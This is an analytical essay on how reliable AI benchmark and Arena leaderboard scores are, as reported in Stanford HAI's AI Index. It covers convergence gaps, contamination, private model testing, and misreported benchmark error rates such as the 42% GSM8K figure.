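The tasks are also small. The original human fixes in METR's sample changed about 17 lines of code on average, and all 500 tasks use a single programming language. "Coding performance" is therefore too broad a name for what the benchmark measures. Vibe Code Bench, another test in the 2026 chapter, requires a model to build a complete web application from a written request, and the best model scored about 57%.

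### Newer coding benchmarks

OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro. It found some contamination there too, but less often, and no model could recite a complete fix.

DeepSWE avoids the problem of published answers by having people write new problems and tests for real projects. According to *Agentic Tests Beyond the Bug Hunt*, DeepSWE solutions need about 5.5 times as many lines of code as those in SWE-bench Pro. In May 2026, the creators of SWE-bench released ProgramBench, in which models must write whole programs from scratch.

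DeepSWE also separates models that looked almost equal on the older benchmark. In the AI Index chart, Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.8% on SWE-bench Verified, one point behind the leader. On DeepSWE it solved 5% of the tasks, while GPT-5.5 solved 70%.

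## Are the leading models getting closer together?

In Arena's public votes, the leading models are much closer together than they were in 2023, and the top few companies were still converging in early 2026. But the best Chinese and open-weight models have fallen further behind since early 2025, and even the top models differ widely on long, difficult tasks.

### Three gaps

The AI Index follows the distance from the first to the tenth model, from closed-weight to open-weight models, and from American to Chinese models. It expresses all three as percentage differences in Arena score:

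| Gap | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| First to tenth model | 11.9% in 2023, 5.4% in early 2025 | Compares companies instead |
| Closed to open weights | 8.0% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 | 15.2% in May 2023, 0.5% in August 2024, 3.4% in March 2026 |
| United States to China | 9.3% in January 2024, 1.7% in February 2025 | 0.4% in February 2025, 2.7% in March 2026 |

In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI concluded that performance "converges at the frontier". The gap between the top two models had shrunk from 4.9% to 0.7%.

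For the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI compared each company's best model and found four companies within 25 points of each other. Anthropic scored 1,503, xAI 1,495, Google 1,494 and OpenAI 1,481. A year earlier, the top four companies had spanned 97 points.

The earlier 97-point spread depended heavily on its date. The fourth company in February 2025 was xAI, with 1,288 points. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), a critical study of Arena, notes that xAI's Grok-3 reached the top of the leaderboard on 4 March. The spread was therefore out of date before the 2025 edition appeared in April.

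The result also depends on how many companies one counts. Both editions chart Google, OpenAI, DeepSeek, xAI, Anthropic, Meta and Mistral. The spread across all seven grew from 133 points in February 2025 to 168 in March 2026. Meta caused the increase, because it had released few competitive models and its best score was only 1,335. Without Meta, the spread fell from 133 points to 87.

HAI says the gap between open-weight and closed-weight models nearly closed in 2024 and reopened in 2025. It attributes the reopening to new closed-weight models, beginning with OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024. But in the same chapter, DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, is only 5 points behind the best American model in February 2025. The gap was 7 points in August 2024, so it was smaller five months after o1-preview came out, and must have reopened later than HAI suggests.

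HAI also writes that six of the top ten Arena models were closed-weight in March 2026, which would mean the other four were open-weight. This conflicts with the chapter's own chart, where the top 15 models score between about 1,464 and 1,510 points. The best open-weight model, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 1,454, which would place it below fifteenth.

### How votes become scores

An Arena user types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models, and votes for one of them or declares a tie. The simplest ranking, by share of votes won, could place a model high just because it faced weak opponents.

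Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 that accounts for the strength of the opponents. The first version of the site used Elo ratings, which chess organisations update after every game. The Bradley–Terry method uses all the votes together to find the scores that make them most likely.

In this method, only the difference between two scores matters. If model A is d points ahead of model B, the chance that a user prefers A's answer is:

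P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

In March 2026, the best closed-weight model led the best open-weight model by 49 points. With that gap, users would choose the closed-weight model's answer 57% of the time (1 / (1 + 10^(−49/400)) ≈ 0.57), if a tie counts as half a win for each side.

| Comparison | Lead in points | Lead as HAI reports it | Chance that users prefer the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over Vicuna-13B, May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
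| Best closed over best open model, August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| o1 over DeepSeek-R1, February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over GLM-5, March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 over Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Any two models 25 points apart | 25 | Varies | 54% |

A lead of 25 points is hard to notice in everyday use, since the weaker model would still win 46 of every 100 votes. Even the best open-weight model of March 2026 would win 43 of every 100 votes against the leader.

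The method can also rank models that have never been compared directly. Suppose users prefer A to B 64% of the time, and B to C 64% of the time. Each lead is worth 100 points, so A is 200 points ahead of C, and the formula predicts that users would prefer A to C 76% of the time. The prediction will be wrong if preferences are inconsistent, for example because C is very good at the questions that A handles badly.

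Singh and colleagues list two further assumptions, that the votes are a fair sample of each model's performance and that some chain of comparisons connects every pair of models.

A vote records which answer someone preferred but not how strongly. A model gets one win whether its answer was only phrased slightly better or was correct when the other model's was wrong.

### Why the percentages have no fixed meaning

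Arena scores have no natural zero. Subtracting 1,000 from every score would not change any prediction, because the formula uses only the differences between scores. The scores of 1,503 and 1,454 would become 503 and 454, and the percentage gap between them would grow from 3.4% to 10.8%, but the chance that users prefer the leader would still be 57%.

Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem. A 20-degree day is 10 degrees warmer than a 10-degree day, but it is not twice as hot, and the ratio would be different in Fahrenheit.

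The percentages also depend on which model's score you divide by. Stanford HAI puts the gap between closed and open-weight models at 3.4% in the text of the 2026 chapter and 3.3% in its list of main findings. Dividing the 49-point difference by the lower score gives 3.4%, and dividing it by the higher score gives 3.3%.

Over several years, measuring the gap in percentages exaggerates the convergence because the scores have risen. Between May 2023 and March 2026, the gap between closed-weight and open-weight models shrank from 174 points to 49, a factor of about 3.6. In percentages, it shrank from 15.2% to 3.4%, a factor of about 4.5.

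The gap between the first and tenth models is easier to interpret in points. The scale on HAI's chart of the top ten in January 2025 runs from 1,300 to 1,380, so a gap of 5.4% must be about 70 points. With that gap, users would have preferred the first model to the tenth about 60% of the time. If the tenth model a year earlier had between 1,100 and 1,150 points, the 11.9% gap was 131 to 137 points, and users would have preferred the first model 68% or 69% of the time. The models did converge, but the drop in how often users would have preferred the first model looks less dramatic than the fall of more than half in the percentage gap.

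### Two accounts of February 2025

The two editions disagree about the same month. According to the 2025 edition, the best American model led the best Chinese one by 23 points in February 2025. In the 2026 edition, the lead in that month is 5 points, and the leading American company has changed as well:

| Best model in February 2025 | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 1,385 | Not stated, but no higher than 1,405 |
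| OpenAI | 1,366 | 1,405 |
| DeepSeek | 1,362 | 1,400 |
| American lead over China | 23 points (1.7%) | 5 points (0.4%) |

The difference between the editions comes almost entirely from Google, which was 23 points ahead of DeepSeek in the earlier edition and at most 5 points ahead in the later one. OpenAI's lead over DeepSeek hardly changed, going from 4 points to 5. DeepSeek's own rise from 1,362 to 1,400 does not mean that its model improved, since the general level of the scores is arbitrary.

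Style is the likely explanation. People tend to vote for longer answers and neat formatting, such as headings and lists. Arena can estimate how many votes a model gains from these features and remove the effect from its score, a method it calls *style control*. The 2026 edition uses scores with style control, but the 2025 edition probably does not, because Arena's main ranking did not apply it at the time. If so, Google's model owed part of its lead to how it presented its answers.

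The date of the data may also have contributed. Old models could have collected more votes against new opponents before HAI exported the data in March 2026. Arena calculates all the scores together, so those votes can change an old model's position.

The 2026 edition is also inconsistent about how DeepSeek compared with the American models. It says in one place that DeepSeek "briefly matched" the top American model and in another that it matched and surpassed the American systems, but the printed scores put it 5 points behind. With a gap that small, the order could easily have changed within the month. To follow a gap over time, it is better to take all the points from one edition, because joining the 1.7% in the 2025 edition to the 2.7% in the 2026 edition would hide most of the American recovery.

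### The gap on ordinary benchmarks

Scores on ordinary benchmarks do have a natural zero, so gaps in percentage points are easier to compare. In the 2025 edition, Stanford HAI gives the American lead over China on four of them:

| Benchmark | American lead at the end of 2023 | American lead at the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, questions from 57 subjects | 17.5 points | 0.3 points |
| MMMU, college questions with images | 13.5 points | 8.1 points |
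| MATH, competition problems | 24.3 points | 1.6 points |
| HumanEval, programming exercises | 31.6 points | 3.7 points |

Chinese models improved quickly, cutting the American lead on HumanEval by almost 28 points in a year. The gap between closed-weight and open-weight models on MMLU also shrank, from 15.9 points to 0.1.

The lead remained largest on MMMU, where the best model scored 78.2%. The best scores on MMLU and MATH were above 90%, and scores this close to the maximum can be similar even when the models differ in ability. The three very small gaps are therefore weaker evidence of equal ability than they seem.

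Gaps like these can also depend on which models a leaderboard has tested. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten possible answers per question, the 2025 edition ranks DeepSeek-R1 first with 84.0%, ahead of OpenAI's o1-mini with 80.3%. But in the 2026 edition's chart, o1 scores 89.3%. The full o1 came out in December 2024, so the Chinese model led only because o1 was missing from the earlier chart.

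By early 2026, the top 15 models on MMLU-Pro scored within just over 4 percentage points of each other. The best Chinese model, Qwen3.5, scored 87.8%, 3.4 points behind Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The older o1 ranked third, ahead of GPT-5 and GPT-5.2, which suggests that the test could no longer separate strong models well.

Scores in the chapter varied more when models had to use tools. On the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether a model can correctly operate other software, the top 15 entries ranged from 56.2% to 77.5%. China's GLM-4.6 scored 72.4%, but DeepSeek's V3.2 was more than 20 points behind the leader, Claude Opus 4.5. Some models appear twice, in two modes, and the mode alone could change a score by 4 points.

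### Private testing and unequal data

HAI's evidence for convergence comes mostly from Arena, so it matters whether Arena treats all companies alike. Singh and colleagues examined about 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 developers and concluded that Arena did not treat them alike. Several of them worked at Cohere, which submits its own models to Arena, and they disclose this in the study.

#### Choosing the best of many versions

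Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and publish only the score of the version they released. The study found 27 private versions from Meta in the weeks before its Llama 4 release. It found ten from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Luck makes the best of several scores too high on average, even if all the versions tested are equally good. If a company tests ten equally good versions and the scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the best score will be about 15 points too high on average.

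The researchers tried this with two identical copies of a Cohere model, Aya-Vision-8B. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four models from other developers scored between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the identical copies' scores had overlapping margins of error, so the difference was ordinary statistical noise. That is correct, but it does not answer the criticism, because a company that chooses the better of two scores benefits from this noise.

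The more important disagreement is about the size of the effect. In a simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing many versions could raise the best score. They report a gain of about 100 points from ten versions in one passage, but about 50 points from 20 versions in another. Arena objected that the gain depends on how much the simulated models differ in quality, and that the researchers had chosen this spread arbitrarily. Arena calculated that a company would gain about 11 points after testing 50 versions with 3,000 votes, and that this advantage would disappear as new votes came in.

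Arena's estimate is plausible if the versions are equally good. On its November 2026 leaderboard, a model with about 4,300 votes had a margin of error of 10 points, which implies a standard deviation of about 5. The best of 50 such scores would be 11 or 12 points too high.

But if the versions really differ, a company can gain more, and the gain will last. Arena considers this a benefit, because its voters help the company find its best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the company will find the version that suits Arena's voters, which may not be the best one for other work.

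An error of 11 points could easily change the order of the top companies in March 2026, when Anthropic, xAI and Google were within 9 points of each other, but it is too small to explain the 49-point gap between closed-weight and open-weight models.

#### Who gets the votes

Developers can also learn from the questions that Arena users send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that closed-weight models received 61.4% of the data, with OpenAI getting 20.4% and Google 19.2%. On some days, a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of the comparisons, while the highest figure for the start-up Reka was 3.3%.

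Arena objected that open models made up 40.9% of its comparisons, and that the study's figure of 8.8% left out models such as Meta's Llama. The dispute is mostly about labels, because the study counts 83 open-weight models, with 29.7% of the data, separately from 41 fully open-source models, with 8.9%. Together they have 38.6%, close to Arena's figure. Arena also said that it shows the best models more often, whoever makes them, because this gives users a better experience.

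To test how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained versions of a model with different amounts of it. When the data made up 70% of the training mixture, the model won 49.9% of its comparisons on a test called ArenaHard, up from 23.5% with none. It improved little on other tasks. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and that another AI model judges the answers, so the result may not apply to real votes.

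The experiment still shows that a model can become much better at Arena-style questions without becoming much better in general. If all the large companies do this, their Arena scores could converge while their models' other abilities remain different. Open-weight developers, with less data per model, could fall behind on Arena for the same reason. No one has measured how much of the 49-point gap comes from this.

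In its reply, Arena promised to state openly that any developer may test several versions, and to mark the models it had retired. It also promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score would be provisional until it had 2,000 new votes.

### The Arena gaps in November 2026

In the last week of November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on Arena with 1,527 points, according to *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a weekly summary of the rankings by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The highest-ranked Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had 1,488. The American lead was 39 points, the same as in March. It had fallen from 2.7% to 2.6% in percentage terms only because both scores were higher.

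The lead had changed a good deal in between:

| Week | Best American model | Best Chinese model | Gap | Chance that users prefer the American model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (AI Index) | 1,503 | 1,464 | 39 points | 56% |
| 27 July to 2 August | 1,509 | 1,496 | 13 points | 52% |
| 31 August to 6 September | 1,507 | 1,489 | 18 points | 53% |
| 23 to 29 November | 1,527 | 1,488 | 39 points | 56% |

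The gap measured in early August was probably a little too small. According to IT之家, Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max had just entered the ranking with 1,496 points, and by early September its score had fallen to 1,480. New models have few votes, so their first scores are less certain. Without Qwen, the August gap would have been 24 points.

The gap between the first and tenth models has shrunk further. In the week of 16 to 22 November, IT之家 listed the tenth model at 1,501 points, 26 behind the leader. Users would prefer the first model to the tenth about 54% of the time, compared with 60% in early 2025.

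But the top ten came from only three companies. Anthropic had six of the models, Google three, Meta one and OpenAI none. A small gap between first and tenth place can therefore mean that one company has released several similar models. The fourth-best company was between 26 and 39 points behind Google, so the top four were slightly further apart than in March.

Meta's return also shows how quickly these positions change. In March its best model was 168 points behind the leader, and in November its new model, Muse Wonder, was fourth, 16 points behind.

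IT之家's tables do not mark which models have open weights. If the best open-weight model was still Chinese, as it was in March, it was at least 39 points behind the leader.

Claude Opus 4.6 led Arena in March with 1,503 points. In November it had the same score but ranked eighth. The best score had risen by only 24 points in those eight months, so users would choose the new leader over the old one about 53% of the time. Either the best models had hardly improved, or most of their improvement no longer showed on ordinary questions. Results on harder work support the second explanation.

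### Do the models converge on harder work?

Arena has separate rankings for more demanding tasks, where the models are further apart. In one, people compare web pages the models built. In the week of 16 to 22 November, the first model was 81 points ahead of the tenth, so users would prefer it 61% of the time. The American lead over China was 73 points, almost twice that in the main ranking.

The differences were larger still in the ranking of agents, which scores each model by how much it improves results, as a percentage. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 27.4%, followed by its Claude Opus 5.5 with 19.1%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 13.9%, and the best Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen4-Max, scored 7.3%. Fable 5.2's lead of 8.3 percentage points was well beyond its margin of error of 3 points.

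Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 were almost equal in the main ranking, with Opus ahead by 3 points. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) found that Fable was no better for most everyday purposes but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

The difference is clear on the Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in 2025 to test AI agents on freelance projects that clients had paid people to do. The score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Fable 5.2 when it announced the model in November 2026. Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%.

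Fable 5.2 completed about twice as many projects as a model that Arena voters liked just as much. Anthropic had reason to make its new model look good, especially since it charges twice as much for Fable 5.2 as for Opus 5.5. The comparison also leaves out GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI's newer model. Even so, a difference of 20 percentage points would be hard to explain by favourable test conditions alone.

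#### A tie on the index, a gap at work

Epoch AI has compared models on tasks from its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects. People grade the results as they would a colleague's work. Models have to gather background information and use tools, which most benchmarks do not require.

In October 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65%. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported results for their successors. GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 percentage points higher.

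The two newer models were roughly equal on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A company choosing between them by that score would have expected similar results, at least on work like Epoch's. The tasks all come from one organisation, so the 17 points may not apply to a hospital or a law firm. None of the six models in the November test met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

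An overall score can hide differences between models because their strengths and weaknesses cancel out. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives an example from the previous pair of models. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 on Epoch's index and Fable 5.1 scored 164, but in software engineering Astra scored 164 and Fable scored 167.

Other tests of professional work produce a different leader. GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and biology. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa et al., 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall, although it describes the model as bad at software engineering. Models with similar general scores can therefore be far apart on a particular kind of work, and the evidence does not show that Anthropic has pulled ahead in everything.

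Arena's method makes such differences hard to see. Suppose two models are equally good at 90% of users' questions, and one of them always wins on the remaining 10%, which are difficult. That model would win 55% of all votes, which would give it a lead of only 35 points. The two would look close on Arena, but someone who asked only the difficult questions would always prefer the stronger model.

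## How reliable are the scores the reports collect?

Most of the scores are real results, but a developer and an independent tester can get very different scores for what seems to be the same model. The benchmarks also contain faulty questions. In the 2026 edition, Stanford HAI warns of "error rates up to 42%" on widely used benchmarks. That figure is wrong because 42 is a number of questions, not a percentage. The real error rate for GSM8K, the benchmark it refers to, is probably about 10%.

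### How the warnings grew

The AI Index held a conference on measurement problems in autumn 2019 and published a paper about them a year later. Stanford HAI's *AI Index 2021 Report* (2021) stated a mission to provide "unbiased, rigorously vetted" data. Its warnings were mostly about tests becoming too easy, though it also described weaknesses in the usual measure of image quality.

By 2025, the AI Index was also discussing wrong answer keys, leaked questions and developers' unusual prompts. The 2026 AI Index gave benchmark reliability its own section, "Benchmarking AI", and made it one of the performance chapter's 11 main findings.

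Many outside researchers share this concern. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review that HAI links to, covers about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 on the limitations of benchmarks.

### Leaked questions

Contamination raises a score because the model can repeat answers it saw in training. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions without having seen the answers, and has memorised the answers to a random tenth of them. It gets that tenth right, plus 60% of the rest, and scores 64%.

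The best-documented case of models memorizing test answers is SWE-bench Verified, where OpenAI found that leading models could reproduce some of the original fixes. Test creators try to prevent this by keeping their questions secret. Epoch AI, for example, has published only 12 of the 338 problems in FrontierMath, its very difficult mathematics test.

OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark and commissioned 300 of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports that OpenAI received many of the problems and solutions before it announced its o3 model. OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and Epoch AI held back a separate set for independent tests. There is no evidence that OpenAI broke the agreement, but outsiders can't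 check this directly.

### o3 and FrontierMath

When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could answer 25% of FrontierMath's questions. Epoch AI tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

Both scores may be correct. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that o3 passed 25% with "aggressive" settings for test-time compute, according to Dataconomy (2025). OpenAI said it had tuned the released version for speed. The higher score therefore probably came from a slower, more expensive system than customers could use. Memorised answers are a less likely explanation for the gap, since they would probably have helped the released model too.

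No other model in Epoch AI's ranking at the time reached 25% either. Crouse writes in *OpenAI's o3* that the best result was between 15% and 19%, from a newer OpenAI model.

Two of the AI Index's best scores for 2024, 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, belong to OpenAI's then-unreleased o3. They show what OpenAI's best system could do in late 2024, though customers could not yet buy access to it.

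### The Llama 4 dispute

In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of its Llama 4 Maverick model on Arena. Meta had tuned this version for conversation, and it came second. The version the public could download ranked 32nd when Arena tested it.

Critics accused Meta of using special versions of its models to improve its ranking, and said it may have trained on benchmark questions. Stanford HAI mentions both accusations and notes that Meta disputed them. The evidence for the first is much stronger, because Meta had described the Arena version as experimental. Nobody seems to have published proof that Meta trained on benchmark questions.

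### One model, two scores

A score also depends on how the tester words the questions. According to Stanford HAI, different wording can change results on MMLU by 4% to 5%, and on the newer MMLU-Pro by about 2%. The leading models are so close together that 2 percentage points would lift the model in 15th place on the MMLU-Pro chart to fifth.

An agent's score also depends on the software around the model. In the 2026 chapter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scores 77.2% on SWE-bench Verified in the timeline of new models but 71.4% in the benchmark chart, a difference of 29 tasks out of 500. The models in the chart all used the same simple agent program, while the timeline figure presumably comes from Anthropic's own set-up.

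Sonnet 4.5 scores 77.2% in the timeline, but in the chart it is more than five points behind Claude Opus 4.5, which leads with 76.8%. Neither score is wrong, but a reader who compared Sonnet's timeline score with Opus's chart score would mistakenly conclude that Sonnet was better.

### Missing documentation

Users often lack the information needed to check a score. *BetterBench* (Reuel, Hardy and colleagues, 2024) assessed 24 benchmarks against 46 good practices and found large differences in quality. Sixteen of the benchmarks were for foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to Stanford HAI's *What Makes a Good AI Benchmark?* Most of the 24 did not report whether differences between scores were statistically significant, and most did not make their results easy to repeat.

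Statistical significance matters because a model may be lucky with the particular questions in a test. For a score of 76.8% on 500 tasks, the 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.768 × 0.232 ÷ 500) ≈ 3.7 percentage points

The next three models in the SWE-bench Verified chart are within 1.2 points of the leader, so their order could easily be due to luck. All the models attempt the same tasks, though, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise than this margin suggests.

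Poor documentation makes it hard for others to find out why two testers disagree, as they did on o3, but it does not make a score wrong.

### Where the 42% came from

Stanford HAI writes that a review, *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025), found invalid questions in nine benchmarks. The reported rates ranged from 2% on MMLU's mathematics questions to 42% on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems.

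For each benchmark, the researchers used statistics to pick the 50 most suspicious questions and asked people with relevant knowledge to review only those. *Precision@50*, the label on HAI's chart, is the share of those 50 that turned out to be invalid. It measures how well the method finds invalid questions. If a benchmark had 1,000 questions and 50 were invalid, a perfect method would have a Precision@50 of 100%, although only 5% of the questions were invalid.

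But 42% is not the correct Precision@50 either. Each of the 50 questions counts for 2%, so every result must be an even percentage, but HAI's chart includes 9%, 23% and 31%. The number beside each bar in the original chart is the count of invalid questions, according to its caption, and Stanford AI Lab describes the numbers the same way in its summary of the study. HAI's staff evidently copied the counts and added percent signs.

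The correct result for GSM8K is 42 out of 50, or 84%. HAI gives that figure in its next sentence, where it says the method achieved "up to 84% precision".

| Benchmark | Figure in the AI Index | Invalid among the 50 flagged | Questions in the test | Minimum share invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, school arithmetic | 42% | 42 (84%) | 997 | 4.2% |
| MMLU, five subjects | 31% | 31 (62%) | 565 | 5.5% |
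| ThaiExam, Thai-language exams | 26% | 26 (52%) | 560 | 4.6% |
| MedQA, medical exams | 23% | 23 (46%) | 998 | 2.3% |
| AIR-Bench, AI safety | 9% | 9 (18%) | 5,693 | 0.2% |
| MMLU, professional medicine | 6% | 6 (12%) | 261 | 2.3% |
| MMLU, clinical knowledge | 6% | 6 (12%) | 252 | 2.4% |
| OpenBookQA, elementary science | 2% | 2 (4%) | 500 | 0.4% |
| MMLU, high-school mathematics | 2% | 2 (4%) | 271 | 0.7% |

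The last column gives the invalid questions found as a share of all the questions in the test. These are minimum figures, because the reviewers checked only 50 questions per benchmark, which was less than 1% of AIR-Bench. The 42 therefore means that at least 4.2% of the GSM8K questions were invalid, and at least one other benchmark has a higher minimum.

### How the method finds suspicious questions

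Truong and colleagues start with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The table for GSM8K covers 90 models.

They assume that a model's total score contains all the information the test gives about its ability. If answers to different questions are otherwise independent, the chance that model i answers question j correctly must then be:

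P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − zⱼ))

Here θᵢ is the model's ability and zⱼ is the question's difficulty. This is the Rasch model, a standard tool for analysing exams. It has the same form as the Arena formula, with a question in place of the opposing model.

In the Rasch model, a more able AI system has a better chance on every question. Systems that get one question right should therefore tend to do better on the others, so no two questions should be negatively correlated. If the best systems fail a question that weaker ones get right, the question may be flawed.

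One GSM8K problem describes a $20,000 car that loses value "at a constant rate of 21% per year" for three years. The answer key subtracts 21% of the original price, $4,200, each year and arrives at $7,400. But a yearly loss of 21% normally applies to the car's current value, which gives about $9,861. A model therefore gets credit only if it repeats the key's mistake.

The researchers tried three statistics for each question: its average correlation with all the other questions, how its links to those questions compare with what chance would produce, and its correlation with the total score. They chose the first to select questions for review. A psychologist who specialises in mathematics assessment reviewed the GSM8K questions, two medical professionals reviewed the medical tests, and a native Thai speaker reviewed ThaiExam.

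A suspicious pattern does not prove that a question is flawed. If a test measures several skills, a fair question can correlate negatively with the rest because some models are good at one skill and bad at another. The method also cannot detect a bad question that every model answers the same way, which is more likely because AI models often have similar training data and designs. The researchers recommend using 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations.

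The reviewers confirmed flaws in 147 of the 450 flagged questions across all nine benchmarks, or about a third, but the share varied widely between benchmarks. It exceeded eight in ten only on GSM8K, though Stanford HAI's *Squashing ‘Fantastic Bugs’* (2025), a news article about the study, gives that figure for flagged questions in general.

### The real error rates

*Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence of how many questions are flawed. The researchers gave questions from 15 benchmarks to several leading models and inspected every question that at least one model got wrong. In a sample of 300 GSM8K questions, 26 were badly written and one had a wrong answer in the key, so 9% were flawed.

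Truong and colleagues used annotations from the same project, which mark 88 of their 997 questions (8.8%) as invalid. Their own reviewer found 16 more, bringing the total to about 10%. The text of both studies also includes a figure of 5%, which does not match these counts. HAI's news article repeats the 5% but applies it to whole benchmarks instead of questions.

The share of invalid questions is higher if marking errors are counted. Truong and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model review the first 100 GSM8K questions, and people then checked its judgements. About 30 were invalid, but for 28 of these the question and answer key were correct, and the marking program had rejected correct answers in a different format, such as "$7.00" instead of "$7". A tester with a better marking program would not have this problem.

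No published figure supports an error rate of 42% for GSM8K. For other benchmarks, 42% may be too low. Vendrow and colleagues rejected 352 of 600 questions (59%) from VQA, which tests models on questions about pictures. Many were ambiguous, such as one that asked whether a baby was wearing socks when the picture did not show whether it was. They also found problems in up to 30% of the questions in reading tests such as SQuAD 2.0. Both VQA and SQuAD 2.0 appear on HAI's human-performance chart.

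The researchers were stricter than most benchmark creators because they wanted tests on which a reliable model could score 100%. An error rate of 59% does not mean that AI scores on VQA are off by 59 points, and flawed questions also lower the human baseline.

Even a small error rate in a benchmark can change a ranking when the leading models have similar scores. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last on the original GSM8K and second on the corrected version.

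Faulty questions can also hide real weaknesses, because researchers often blame the remaining errors on the test when models reach about 95%. Vendrow and colleagues found that models still failed some simple questions after the tests were corrected. In one, someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink. Most of the models could not correctly say whether "it" was the pen or the coffee.

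### Contradictions inside the 2026 chapter

The 42% is not the only questionable number in the chapter. Several others differ from one page to another:

| Figure | One version | Another version | Likely reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lead of closed-weight over open-weight models | 3.3% | 3.4% | Division by different scores |
| Best score on ClockBench | 50.1% | 50.6% | Misprint |
| Human baseline on ClockBench | 90.1% | 90.7% | Unclear |
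| Best Arena score, Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,503 | About 1,510 | Possibly data from different dates |

The best ClockBench score is almost certainly 50.6%, not the 50.1% given in the chapter's list of main findings, which is the part people are most likely to quote. The benchmark has 180 clocks, and every score in HAI's chart corresponds to a whole number of them. Reading 91 clocks correctly gives 50.6%, but no whole number of clocks gives 50.1%.

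The two versions of the clock-reading figure differ by less than one percentage point, as do the two versions of the open-weight figure. Both versions therefore support the chapter's conclusions that people read clocks far better than the best model did and that closed-weight models were slightly ahead of open-weight ones. The Arena difference of about 7 points matters more, because only 9 points separated the top three companies in March 2026.

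It is better to cite numbers from the chapter's charts than from its list of main findings, and to name the chart. "About half" is a safer description of the best clock score than 50.1%. Any figure that an argument depends on is worth checking against the original leaderboard or paper, a check the 42% would have failed.

### Does openness make up for the errors?

Stanford HAI names the source under its charts, publishes the raw data and says it assumes company results are accurate. It also warns that contamination and unusual prompts can make scores misleading. This openness helps readers catch errors such as the mistake about GSM8K, which is easy to find because HAI kept the label "Precision@50" on the chart and linked to the study.

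But readers of the main findings see "error rates up to 42%" without the label. HAI had also published its article with the 5% figure four months before the 2026 edition came out, so its staff had good reason to question a number more than eight times as high.

Publishing the raw data also does more to expose copying mistakes than inflated scores. If a company reports a result that customers cannot reproduce, the raw data will contain the same result, and only a new test can reveal the problem. A general warning about company scores doesn't tell readers which points on a chart to distrust. HAI could mark whether the developer or an independent group ran each test. Its SWE-bench Verified chart already comes close, with a footnote explaining that all the models used the same agent program.

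The errors matter more for small differences between scores than for large ones. The best score on OSWorld rose from about 12% to 66.3%, and errors of five or ten points could not explain a gain that large, but they could easily change which company is in first place.

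## How have the reports' statements about what AI cannot do held up?

Most of the limits that the AI Index named between 2022 and 2026 lasted less than two years, and several lasted only months. In the 2026 edition, for example, Stanford HAI wrote that AI models were much worse than people at rigorous mathematical proofs. Five months later, AI agents solved one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The limits on household work have lasted longer, although the best teams' success rate in the main simulated test more than tripled in a year.

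Most of the statements described results at the time rather than making forecasts. When HAI wrote in April 2024 that AI trailed people in competition mathematics, it was correctly describing scores from late 2023. AI soon passed that limit, which doesn't make the statement a mistake but shows how quickly such statements can go out of date.

The table's last column shows the time from the month an edition came out until AI caught up with people or, for planning, with the best specialised software. "Open" means that AI had not caught up, or was still far from a perfect score, at the date of the later result.

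| Edition | Stated limit | Score then | Later result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
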